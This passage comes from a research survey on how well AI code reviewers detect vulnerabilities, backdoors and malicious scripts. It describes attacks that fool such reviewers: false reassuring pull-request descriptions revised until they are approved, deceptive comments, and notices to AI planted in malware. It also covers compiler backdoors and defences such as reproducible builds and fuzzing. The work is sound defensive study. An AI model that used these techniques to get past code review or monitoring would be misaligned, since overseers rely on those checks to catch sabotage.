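| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 4% | 97% | 31% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68% | 9% | 68% | 20% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 54% | 95% | 33% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 79% | 93% | 41% | 37% |

The "told the code is safe" columns show results for the stronger of the two reassuring instructions. Under neutral instructions, GPT-4o-mini flagged nearly all the flawed files, but it also flagged nearly all the repaired ones, so it was hardly distinguishing between them. Its drop to flagging almost none of the flawed files when told the code was safe therefore doesn't show a collapse in its ability to find vulnerabilities.

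Mitropoulos and colleagues checked by hand whether each warning about a flawed file identified the actual vulnerability. Under neutral instructions, most didn't. For DeepSeek V3, the reassuring instruction reduced the share of flawed files it flagged by 43 percentage points but the share in which it found the actual flaw by only 4, so most of the warnings it stopped giving had been wrong. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, lost most of their correct detections.

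The paper concludes that telling models code is safe increases missed flaws much more than telling them it is flawed increases false alarms. The difference is partly because false alarm rates had little room to rise. GPT-4o-mini flagged 97% of the repaired files even without a suggestion that they were flawed. The published comparison also omits how often the models flagged repaired files they were told were safe. Shahriar and colleagues tested both kinds of file with reassuring and alarming information, and found that detections and false alarms changed by similar amounts.

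All four models missed 34 of the flaws under the strong reassuring instruction. Memory errors made up 23 of these (68%) but only 40% of the flawed files. Many of the 34 were caused by a missing check at the edge of a permitted range, and an author can plausibly describe such a check as unnecessary. Mitropoulos and colleagues therefore agree with Melo and colleagues that memory errors are hard for AI reviewers, although the two groups measured this differently.

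### Attackers who can revise the description

In the second experiment, the false reassurance came from the pull request's author, as it would in a real attack. The researchers reversed real security fixes, as Melo and colleagues later did, and presented the changes as improvements.

The researchers first showed GitHub Copilot the 34 flaws that all four models had missed. Copilot recommended rejecting 22 of the changes and accepting six, and gave mixed advice about the other six. When the researchers told it to ignore the description and look only at the code, it rejected all 12 changes it had failed to reject before.

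They then tried 17 vulnerabilities from ten projects that use Anthropic's Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. They ran these reviews on private copies of the projects, with each project's own instructions. An AI system wrote the false descriptions. If the reviewer didn't approve a change, the attacking system could read the review and revise the description up to three times, but it couldn't edit the code.

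| Stage | Approved | Mixed advice | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First description (17 changes) | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| After up to three revisions (the 8 not yet approved) | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The reviewer eventually approved 16 of the 17 changes. It also approved one of these when it had no description, because the flaw mattered only in unusual configurations. The researchers therefore attribute 15 approvals, or 88% of the changes, to the false descriptions.

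In one case, the description included a supposed proof that nobody could bypass a project's access controls, and the reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security. Without the description, the same reviewer called the change a critical security concern. The reviewer could have tested the proof against the code, so reviewers may fail to test even a testable claim if it looks rigorous enough.

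These approval rates are far higher than the 2% for Claude Opus 4.7 in *SEVRA-BENCH*. One likely reason is that Claude Code used the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless a project specified another model. The chance to revise also mattered a great deal, since nine changes passed at the first attempt and seven more passed after revision. The attackers in *SEVRA-BENCH* did not have that chance, and Claude Opus 4.7 might do considerably worse against an author who can keep trying.

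A dishonest agent that tests its program on the other side's model can test its explanations there too. The reader then sees one polished explanation and cannot tell how many others failed.

### Reviewing without the description

Withholding the description removed most of the effect. Claude Code rejected 11 of the 16 changes it had previously approved. When it was also told to ignore anything the author had written about the change, it rejected four of the remaining five. Some of its reviews still referred to the author's words, which it could find elsewhere in the pull request. This suggests that telling a model to ignore text is less reliable than removing it.

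Shahriar and colleagues combined forged information about a change with a fake report from an earlier scan. This attack suppressed up to 97% of the detections that models had made without it, and asking the models to disregard such information was not enough to stop it. Copilot recovered perfectly in the study by Mitropoulos and colleagues, but that result comes from 12 cases with simpler descriptions, so it is weak evidence that an instruction would be enough against a determined author.

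Neither group measured how removing the description affects honest authors. Mitropoulos and colleagues tested the defence only on harmful changes. Without an explanation, the reviewer might also reject a change whose author had a good reason for removing a check.

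## False comments and very large files

An author can also put reassurance in the program's comments, the notes that programmers leave for each other. Comments don't affect what a program does, but they come with the code, so withholding a pull request's description doesn't remove them. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such comments mislead AI readers. One found no significant effect, and the other reported a drop in detection of 14 percentage points. File size mattered far more than the comments and probably caused most of that drop.

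### Deceptive comments in short programs

Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, asked eight models to find the one vulnerability in each of 100 programs, typically 15 to 60 lines long. Each program came in several versions with identical code but different comments. One version had no comments, one had neutral comments, and one described the flaw honestly. The other versions used five kinds of deceptive comment. Two kinds misdescribed the code or claimed that a security team had approved it. The other three, which Thornton tested on only 30 programs, invented detailed sign-offs, cited real standards in support of a false argument, or surrounded the flaw with long notes about harmless lines.

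The main comparison was between code without comments and code whose comments claimed prior approval.

| Model | Detection without comments | Detection with deceptive comments | Flaws newly missed | Flaws newly found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
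| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

Thornton classes the first five models as commercial and the last three as open-source. The significance test uses only the flaws on which a model changed its verdict. If comments have no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Sonar Pro's split of five to two is unremarkable for seven coin tosses. No model came closer to significance than DeepSeek Chat, which did better with the deceptive comments.

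With so few changes, the test could fail to detect a modest effect on a single model. Even five newly missed flaws and none newly found would have given a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The combined results are more convincing, because in 773 comparisons the models newly missed 48 flaws and newly found 53.

However, the scoring could have hidden some of the effect. An answer counted as a detection if it contained a keyword for the flaw, so a model might get credit for repeating a comment's claim that the flaw was absent. Thornton argues that any bias cancels out because the same keywords apply to the code with and without comments, but only the commented code contains such a claim to repeat. A check of 14 answers about code with the more elaborate comments found one that got credit this way.

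Those elaborate comments did little to improve detection. They at first seemed to raise it by 2 to 11 points, but the 30 programs included none in Java, the language with the lowest detection rate. The commercial models had already found 98.0% of the flaws in these programs without any comments.

Some flaws were hard to find regardless of the comments. Four of the five commercial models missed a login check whose running time revealed secret data. Three missed a race condition, in which something changes between a permission check and the action it permits. Three also missed a set of Java access rules that were each correct but unsafe in combination. A dishonest author who chose a flaw like these might not need false comments to hide it.

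Thornton wrote the comments in advance and didn't revise them in response to the models' answers, so the reassuring result applies to authors who can't make such revisions. As with pull-request descriptions, authors who can revise do much better. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports that adaptive comments succeeded more than 90% of the time against four vulnerability detectors, although these detectors were built on small or older models.

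### Notices to AI in malicious scripts

Cloudflare runs a large network that websites use to deliver their pages, and customers can run small programs called Workers on it. In March 2026 the company's threat research team, Cloudforce One, found a script containing thousands of lines of notices in several languages, addressed to AI reviewers and saying that the code was harmless.

To test whether this works, Cloudflare (2026) added similar notices to 100 scripts it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for disguising internet traffic. Seven unnamed models judged whether each script was malicious, in versions with 1 to 1,000 notices scattered through the code. The experiment took 18,400 calls to the models.

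Adding 20 notices changed six models' detection rates by −5 to +10 percentage points. The rate for the seventh, one of the cheaper models, fell from 90% to 67%. With 1,000 notices, five of the seven models detected more scripts than they had with none, presumably because honest programmers don't insist so often that their code is safe.

Cloudflare also grouped the results by how much of each file the comments took up.

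| Comments as a share of the file | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| None added | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 98.9% |

The company concludes that false comments deceive the model best when they make up a tiny part of the file, because they then influence it without making it suspicious. But the company's results by file size suggest another explanation.

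### How file size can look like an effect of comments

| File size | Number of scripts | Detection without added notices | Detection with 20 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

A 3 MB script has about three million characters, roughly as many as *War and Peace*. The models caught nearly all the scripts under 500 KB, but even without any added notices they missed more than four in five of the largest ones.

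The share of a file taken up by comments depends on the file's size as well as the number of comments. Twenty 500-character notices make up about 9% of a script that was originally 100 KB, but only 0.3% of one that was 3 MB. The largest scripts therefore mostly stay in the "under 1%" group, while small scripts leave it after a few notices. The heavily commented groups consist mainly of small scripts, which the models usually caught anyway.

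A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Without added notices, the models detected 17.6% of scripts over 3 MB and an average of 91% of the others. Suppose the notices had no effect, and let *x* be the share of very large scripts in the "under 1%" group. The group's detection rate would then be

17.6% × *x* + 91% × (1 − *x*) = 53.3%

which gives *x* ≈ 51%. Very large scripts would have to make up about half of the group, compared with a third of the whole collection.

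That is plausible. Cloudflare's table covers 4,072 judgements of scripts with added notices, and 2,528 of them are in the "under 1%" group. If a third of the 4,072 (about 1,350) involved very large scripts and nearly all of those fell in the "under 1%" group, they would make up about half of that group, and file size could explain the entire drop. The estimate is rough because Cloudflare doesn't say how large the scripts in each group were and leaves out files in which comments took up 10–25%.

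Comparing scripts of the same size avoids the problem. Weighted by the number of scripts in each size range, the effect of 20 notices averages almost exactly zero, and a single notice lowered detection by less than two percentage points. The notices may still have made the largest scripts harder to detect, since detection there fell from 17.6% to 12.3%, but the models were already missing most of those scripts.

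### Cut-off files and buried code

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In Cloudflare's test, the limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so no model could read the whole of any script over 3 MB. The researchers shortened 47 scripts to fit, and the models could not have detected any malicious lines in the parts that were cut off.

Cloudflare says that models also missed malicious code in their input when thousands of lines of harmless library code surrounded it. But it doesn't report results separately for complete and shortened scripts, so it isn't clear how much of the low detection rate is due to the surrounding code.

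The model with the smallest context window had the highest detection rate, at 90%. Only 67 of the 100 scripts were 3 MB or smaller, so it must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 larger ones. It could read no more than about an eighth of each of those, so it may have flagged large scripts because of their size, including harmless ones.

There is better evidence that surrounding code can distract a model even when all the code fits in its context window. In *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 missed 16.3% of the complete malicious JavaScript projects that fitted, but only 2.0% when the researchers had picked out the malicious part by hand. The difference was much smaller or absent in four other programming languages. In practice, nobody would have picked out the malicious part beforehand.

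The effect may appear only in long programs. *SoK* (2025), a review of security issues in AI coding tools, found that models detected vulnerabilities better as functions got longer, up to its longest category, 90 lines or more. Thornton's tests with short programs therefore don't show how the same models would handle a very large file.

AI coding agents can search a project instead of reading it all at once, but they can still miss flaws. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The flaws they missed tended to be in larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both agents searched for functions that reserve memory but overlooked one specific to the project, so they missed a flaw that depended on it.

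*CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, September 2026) has the closest results for newer models. The study tested three inexpensive models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 4,884 files from npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages. Half the files were malicious. Depending on the model and procedure, 7–12% of all the malicious files were missed, but among the 512 largest files, 28–40% of the malicious ones were missed. In most set-ups, about 30% of these large files were too long to analyse. The researchers counted them as harmless, as an automatic scanner might, so many of the misses may be files that no model read.

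Their remedy was a tool that decodes disguised text, removes comments and cuts code that seems irrelevant. If a file was still too long, the models read only its three most suspicious parts. This reduced the miss rate for large files to 16–22%. Across the whole collection, however, the tool made GPT-5.6 Luna miss more malicious files, by 3.6 percentage points in one set-up. Removing code can evidently remove evidence, and a dishonest programmer who knew what the tool looks for could try to make it cut that evidence.

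An agent choosing a partner can refuse any program too long to read in full, an option that a company scanning every upload may not have. The agent would lose some honest partners whose programs include large libraries, but it would avoid treating unread programs as safe.

### Whether to remove comments

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code, and Thornton recommends against it, but neither has much evidence. Cloudflare doesn't report testing removal, and its results for scripts of the same size suggest that removing the notices would have helped little.

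Thornton's main evidence is DeepSeek Chat's detection rate, which fell from 93.0% with deceptive comments to 89.0% when Thornton removed them. But that four-point difference was not statistically significant in Thornton's main comparison. Comments could still be useful in a long and unfamiliar program, where a reader has more to work out.

A reader could analyse the program both with and without comments and raise an alarm if either analysis finds a problem. Thornton tried this and measured a detection rate of 96.1% at twice the computing cost. A second analysis can also increase false alarms, which Thornton did not measure.

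One easy defence is to tell models not to trust comments. In Thornton's main comparison, deceptive comments made the commercial models miss 14 flaws that they found in uncommented code. With this instruction, the number fell to four. But Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that such instructions gave limited protection when an attacker could revise the comments. Filtering out claims that the model couldn't verify, or analysing the code separately without comments, worked much better. It makes sense for two agents that don't trust each other to start from the code alone and read the author's explanation afterwards.

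### Help from static analysis

Static analysis tools examine code without running it, usually by applying fixed rules. Thornton's most successful defence gave the models a list of what such tools had found and asked them to verify it. Detection rose to 96.9% across four commercial models, which had scored between 92% and 94% on code with deceptive comments.

That gain probably overstates how much static analysis would help against hidden defection. Thornton had already confirmed that static tools could detect every flaw in the test, so the models received useful hints. Real flaws are often harder for such tools to find. In Li and colleagues' test on C and C++ projects, the widely used analyser CodeQL found 15 of 110 known vulnerabilities, and two other traditional tools found none. As with Wheeler's countermeasures, a dishonest author could also check beforehand whether the analyser flags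 the program.

The percentages are not quite comparable. Another of Thornton's defences warned models about suspicious comments. It scored 95.1% even though it recovered none of the flaws the models had missed before, so the scores for the defences must include easier cases than the original comparison. The hints also named the suspected flaw, so the keyword scoring could have given credit to a model that only repeated a hint.

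Thornton also did not test wrong hints, which had led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to flag more repaired code in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) points out that evaluations of systems combining language models with static analysis measure the final result without isolating how the model treats correct and incorrect evidence.

Tools may help more by supplying facts about the program than by suggesting a verdict. Li and colleagues gave the two coding agents a complete list of the functions that a project used to reserve and release memory. Codex then found 45 of 50 memory leaks instead of 34, and Claude Code found 48 instead of 40. The list did not indicate whether any particular piece of code was flawed. It was perfect, though, and a tool's output might not be.

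### Predicting what a program will do

Misleading text had a much larger effect when models had to predict a program's behaviour. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 questions about short Python programs. In the main task, models had to predict a program's output for a given input. Changes that left the correct answer the same reduced accuracy by a relative average of 23.2%, so a model that had answered 60% of questions correctly would fall to about 46%.

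Misleading text was only part of the cause, because half the weight in this average comes from changes to the code itself, such as renaming variables, making conditions more complicated and adding code that never runs. An earlier version of the paper by Lam and colleagues gives separate figures.

| Change to the program | Relative drop when answering directly | Relative drop when reasoning step by step |
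|---|---|---|
| Altered code structure | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| False comments | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| False messages that the program prints | 23.6% | 19.6% |
| A plausible but wrong hint about the answer | 19.7% | 6.2% |

Reasoning models mostly did better. Misleading text never lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by more than 3.4 percentage points, but the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, fell from 100% to about 72% on one set of questions when the code contained a wrong hint. These models are much weaker than those of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes on such short programs.

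Thornton's results may differ from those of Lam and colleagues because the tasks differ. A model can recognise a familiar vulnerability, such as SQL injection, without working out everything the program does. Predicting an output requires following the program step by step, and a model may skip that work if a comment appears to give the answer.

An agent checking whether another program will defect also has to predict behaviour, so the *CodeCrash* task is closer to its problem. But that task supplies the input, while the agent has to consider every situation in which the program might defect. A second task in the study gave the models an output and asked for an input that would produce it, which is more like looking for a trigger. False comments did not reduce accuracy on this task, but when models answered directly, wrong hints reduced it by 20% and altered code structure reduced it by 27%.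 The models could give any input that worked, but a hidden defection might have only one trigger.

Cloudflare's scripts are more realistic in another way, because people wrote them to do harm. But phishing scripts often resemble each other, whereas a program written to cheat in a particular deal might not resemble anything a model has seen. None of the three studies asked models to predict the behaviour of a long program whose author was trying to deceive them.

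### Missing false alarm rates

Neither Thornton nor Cloudflare measured false alarms, because every program in their tests was flawed or malicious. This matters most for Cloudflare's detection rate of nearly 99% on heavily commented scripts, because the models might have flagged any script with that many reassuring comments, even a harmless one.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues did include harmless files. Their models wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the large ones, and at most 2.9% after the tool had shortened them. These rates are encouraging, but the researchers treated a file as harmless if it was too long for a model to read, so those files could never cause a false alarm.

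*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. The faults were ordinary bugs rather than attempts to deceive, but models that detect hidden defection at almost the same rate could also differ greatly in how many honest partners they reject.

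## Checking the program that actually runs

Nearly all the readers described so far judged source code, but computers generally run machine code that a compiler produces from it. Whoever controls the compiler, or the server that distributes the compiled program, can add behaviour that appears nowhere in the source, so even a perfect reader could approve the source and then run a different program. *Reproducible Builds* (2021) points out that people now run far more software than they compile themselves, so most of them depend on someone else to compile it.

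### Thompson's compiler

In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how bad this problem can get. His argument depends on the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so programmers compile the source of each new version with the old one.

As a result, a compiler can contain information that isn't in its source. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, an unprintable character that programmers write as a short code. To add this code to the language, they first have to put the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the number with the short code, because the new compiler already translates the code to 11. The number then appears nowhere in the source, but each compiler still builds it into the next.

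A saboteur can use the same effect. Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a password that let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both changes from the source. Neither the compiler's source nor the login program's source then contained the backdoor, but every newly compiled login program still accepted his password.

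According to *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010), Thompson actually used the sabotaged compiler against another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, and also altered the tool the group would have used to inspect machine code. The group never detected the attack, and the compiler never left Bell Labs. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the idea earlier, in a 1974 security evaluation for the US Air Force.

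Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" makes untrusted code safe. Better readers don't change this, because the login program's source contains no sabotage to find. Using a language such as Python, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents did, doesn't help either. People run Python source directly, but the interpreter that runs it is usually a compiled program, so, as Wheeler notes, the attacker can move the sabotage there.

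### Rebuilding the program

The obvious check is to compile the source again and compare the result with the distributed program. This works only if compiling the same source always gives the same file, and often it doesn't, for example because some compilers write the current time into the file. A *reproducible build* removes such differences. *Lila* (2026) defines it as a build in which given source code, compiled in a defined software environment, reliably produces a bit-for-bit identical file on any machine and at any time. A mismatch then means that something has gone wrong, possibly that someone has tampered with the program.

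Someone still has to rebuild the program to check it. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that very few independent verifiers exist, and that users benefit only if the software that installs programs acts on their findings.

The developers of Debian Linux have begun to do this. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that Debian would keep new packages out of its next release if nobody could reproduce them, and would block updates that made an existing package irreproducible. Gevers (2026) added in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions. The rule was practical because most of the work was already done. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported that more than 98% of the packages for the next release could already be reproduced.

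Rebuilding catches an attacker who alters the compiled program, but not one who alters the source package, because the rebuild will compile the backdoor too. It also misses Thompson's attack if everyone rebuilds with the same sabotaged compiler, because they will all get the same sabotaged program and the files will match.

### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler answers Thompson by using a second compiler. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in a short post in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail under the name *diverse double-compiling*.

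Call the suspect compiler A and its published source *s*. Let T be an unrelated compiler, and write c(*s*, T) for the program that results from compiling *s* with T. The check takes two compilations and a comparison:

X = c(*s*, T)

Y = c(*s*, X)

Is Y identical to A?

X's machine code will differ from A's because T translates C differently. But if *s* really is the source of A, both programs carry out the instructions in *s* and will produce the same output from the same input. Compiling *s* with A should reproduce A, which Wheeler recommends confirming beforehand. Compiling *s* with X should therefore also produce A, bit for bit.

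Now suppose that A contains Thompson's sabotage. The sabotage survives only when A compiles its own successor, and A never runs during these two compilations. X and Y therefore don't contain the sabotage, so Y differs from A.

T only has to be free of sabotage that would affect this particular compilation in the same way. An attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers to match, and Wheeler suggests making this harder by choosing a T that is much older than A or runs on a different kind of computer.

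Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, formally proves that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrates it on four compilers, including a small one that someone had deliberately corrupted and the large, widely used GCC. The practical difficulty was finding out exactly how a compiler had been built. Wheeler found it hard to recreate the GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, even with help from the company behind Fedora, because distributors don't always record the necessary details.

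Wheeler recommends running the check on every release if possible, because an attacker could put self-perpetuating sabotage into the source of one release and remove it from the next. A reviewer who read only the latest source would then miss it. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) favours another defence, bootstrappable builds, in which programmers build the compiler step by step from a starting point small enough to inspect.

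All these methods show only that the compiled program matches its source. Wheeler warns that the source may still be misleading, and cites the Underhanded C Contest as evidence. Åkesson's program for inspecting warheads would pass a reproducible-build check, since its compiled form does exactly what its source specifies. A match makes the source worth reading, but someone still has to read it correctly. If the other party runs the program on its own computer, a match also doesn't prove that the computer is running the file that was checked.

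### Looking for backdoors in machine code

When there is no source code to compare, a reviewer has only the machine code to read. Compilation removes most of what makes a program readable, including the names of variables and functions and often the way the programmer divided up the work. Decompilers turn machine code back into something resembling source code, but with meaningless names.

In February 2026 the company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a test of whether AI agents can find backdoors this way. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra to find them* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team worked with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse-engineering expert, to add backdoors by hand to four open-source server programs. The agents received the compiled programs without source code and could use two free decompilers, Ghidra and Radare2. In most tasks,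 an agent had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function that held it.

Quesma later added more models. Its results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 33 tasks and 26 combinations of model and setting. Some tasks test only whether agents can operate the tools, and others use clean programs.

| Model | Backdoors found and located |
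|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest reasoning setting | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 18% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, default setting | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 2% |

The reasoning setting controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. GPT-5.2-Codex scored five times as high at its highest setting as at its default. But the newer GPT-5.4 did much worse at its own highest setting, so neither more reasoning nor a later release date guarantees a good result.

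These scores may understate how often an agent would have refused a bad program. An agent failed the task if it correctly reported a backdoor but gave the wrong address, even though the warning would have been enough for someone deciding whether to trust the program. But an agent that gave the wrong address may have mistaken a harmless function for a backdoor and been right about the program by luck.

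Across the models in the original test, agents reported problems in clean programs 28% of the time. In one case, Gemini 3 Pro wrongly claimed, in detail, that an ordinary setting let an attacker run commands. The source code treated the setting as a number and never ran it, and several of the things the model described did not exist.

### Two readers with nearly the same detection rate

GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting found 46% of backdoors and raised no false alarms on clean programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs.

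Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2-Codex each examined 1,000 programs, 10 of which had backdoors like those in the test. Each model would find about five of the backdoors. Gemini 3.1 Pro would also wrongly flag about 168 honest programs, while GPT-5.2-Codex would wrongly flag none if its false-positive rate held up. GPT-5.2-Codex would therefore be far more useful to agents that want to cooperate with honest strangers, despite its slightly lower detection rate.

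Quesma tested few clean programs, so the rate may not hold up. Its *BinaryAudit / gpt-5* records 95 GPT-5 runs on the 33 tasks, or about three per task. If eight of the tasks used clean programs and GPT-5.2-Codex also had three tries at each, its perfect record would come from 24 runs. A model that actually raises false alarms 12% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of raising none in 24 runs. Repeated runs on the same program are also weaker evidence than runs on different programs. Grabowski and colleagues would want a false alarm rate below 0.001% for practical use, which this test is far too small to confirm.

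GPT-5.2-Codex found nearly half of the backdoors and made no false accusations in the tests with clean versions of three of the servers. GPT-5 also made no false accusations in those tests, but it found only 2% of the backdoors.

### Finding the right function and explaining it away

The agents did best when a backdoor used something that looked out of place. For example, a backdoor in the web server lighttpd ran commands that an attacker hid in an ordinary-looking request, and Claude Opus 4.5 found it within five minutes. The agent listed the system functions that each part of the program used, noticed that one part could run commands, and traced that ability to a function whose surviving name referred to a "debug header". It then read the decompiled function and confirmed that the rest of the program used it.

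Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that the people who planted it called "embarrassingly obvious". They had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses to computers, so that it would run any command that arrived in a certain part of a message. Claude found the function and saw that it ran commands. But dnsmasq has a legitimate feature that runs scripts when it assigns an address, and Claude decided it was probably looking at that feature. It moved on to other functions and never went back to check where the command came from, which would have shown that a stranger on the network could supply it.

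The agent knew enough about dnsmasq to think of an innocent explanation, and accepted it without testing it. No false comment or description had misled the agent. A capable reader can evidently come up, unaided, with the kind of reassuring story that attackers had to supply in the pull-request experiments. A dishonest author might exploit this by choosing a program in which the suspicious operation also has a normal use.

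The size of the programs also made backdoors harder to find. Many programs contained hundreds or thousands of functions, while a backdoor was often about a dozen lines. Grabowski and colleagues saw agents decompile functions more or less at random, or use up all their context on harmless library code. A human expert would more likely have started with the parts that handle messages from outside.

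Grabowski and colleagues did not try to disguise these backdoors much, and say that a skilled human could have spotted them relatively easily. The same models would probably find fewer than half of the backdoors that a careful attacker had hidden. Quesma also restricted the test to programs that free decompilers handled reasonably well, leaving out those written in Go. Commercial tools can read Go programs, so agents with better tools might do better than these scores suggest.

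Quesma designed the benchmark, ran it and published the results itself. It has released the tasks, so others can check its work, but future models may also be trained on them. The published results include none of the strongest models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The best score among the tested models rose from 21% for one released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026, so current models may well do considerably better.

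### Reading only what changed

An inspector with an earlier version of the program can avoid much of the searching by examining only the differences. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* tested this on compiled programs, including the XZ Utils library that contained the 2024 backdoor.

A tool first compared the compromised version with an earlier one and found 79 functions that differed. A language model summarised each function and rated how sensitive its behaviour was, for example whether it used the network or changed system files. A model then judged whether the update was malicious based on the five functions with the highest ratings.

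GPT-5 judged the update malicious, and its summaries described the added functions as unusual for a compression library. The smaller GPT-5 mini also rated the relevant functions highly, but it called the update harmless after reading its own summaries. It changed its verdict after reading GPT-5's. GPT-5 reached the right verdict from either set. GPT-5 mini had noticed the evidence without drawing the right conclusion from it, much as Claude Opus 4.6 did with dnsmasq.

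This is only one backdoor, and people had analysed it publicly for more than a year, so GPT-5 may have recognised it. The paper's larger experiment is a better guide, though it used only the smaller models. The researchers planted three kinds of malware in six open-source projects and tested the models on 294 malicious updates and 98 clean ones. At its best, GPT-5 mini detected 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

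The 98% is high largely because three out of four updates were malicious. It corresponds to about four false alarms among the 98 clean updates, but the paper's figures for the individual projects suggest about twice as many. If only one update in a hundred were malicious, most of the alarms would be false.

### Watching what a program does

Another approach is to run the program and see whether it misbehaves, but it is hard to find a backdoor's trigger among a vast number of possible inputs.

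*Fuzzing* makes this more practical than it sounds. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. It records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new, and changes them slightly to reach more. Modern fuzzers can also break a comparison with a secret value into steps. A four-byte secret has about 4.3 billion possible values, but a fuzzer that can check each byte separately needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses.

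Fuzzers normally look for crashes, but a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) therefore built their first tool, *ROSA*, to watch a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. They reasoned that similar inputs should lead to similar requests. If a program normally responds to a wrong password with an error message, but one particular wrong password makes it start a new program with full privileges, that difference suggests a backdoor.

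ROSA first runs the fuzzer for a minute, which is normally too short to find a trigger, to collect examples of ordinary behaviour. It then fuzzes the program for much longer, matches each new input with the example that took the most similar path through the code, and reports any difference in the types of system call the program makes on the two.

The researchers tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were real, and a researcher who had not worked on the tool planted the other ten. ROSA found every backdoor at least once, taking an hour and a half on average. It succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, and in all 24 failures the fuzzer never reached the trigger. But ROSA doesn't give a final verdict, so a person had to examine an average of seven suspicious inputs per program, at about two minutes each.

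### Behaviour that is both new and unusual

A project that receives changes every day can't spend eight hours and an expert's time on each one. The same researchers built LILY to check a change in ten minutes without human help, by comparing the revised program with the version before it. LILY raises an alarm only if an input makes the revised program behave in a way that is both

- unusual, because its combination of system calls doesn't match any that the revised program produces on a collection of ordinary inputs, and
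- new, because the previous version doesn't behave that way when given the same input.

Requiring a behavior to be both new and unusual removes false alarms that either requirement alone would let through. If an update lets a program save its files online, that behavior is new but not unusual, because the revised program does it regularly. An error report that a program has always sent in one rare situation is unusual but not new. A backdoor that starts a command line for one secret user name meets both requirements.

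Kokkonis and colleagues measured how much the combination helps by running LILY on 432 harmless changes and 50 harmless releases, 20 times each.

| What raises an alarm | False alarms on single changes | False alarms on releases |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual behaviour | 14% | 20% |
| New behaviour | 10% | 58% |
| Behaviour that is both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

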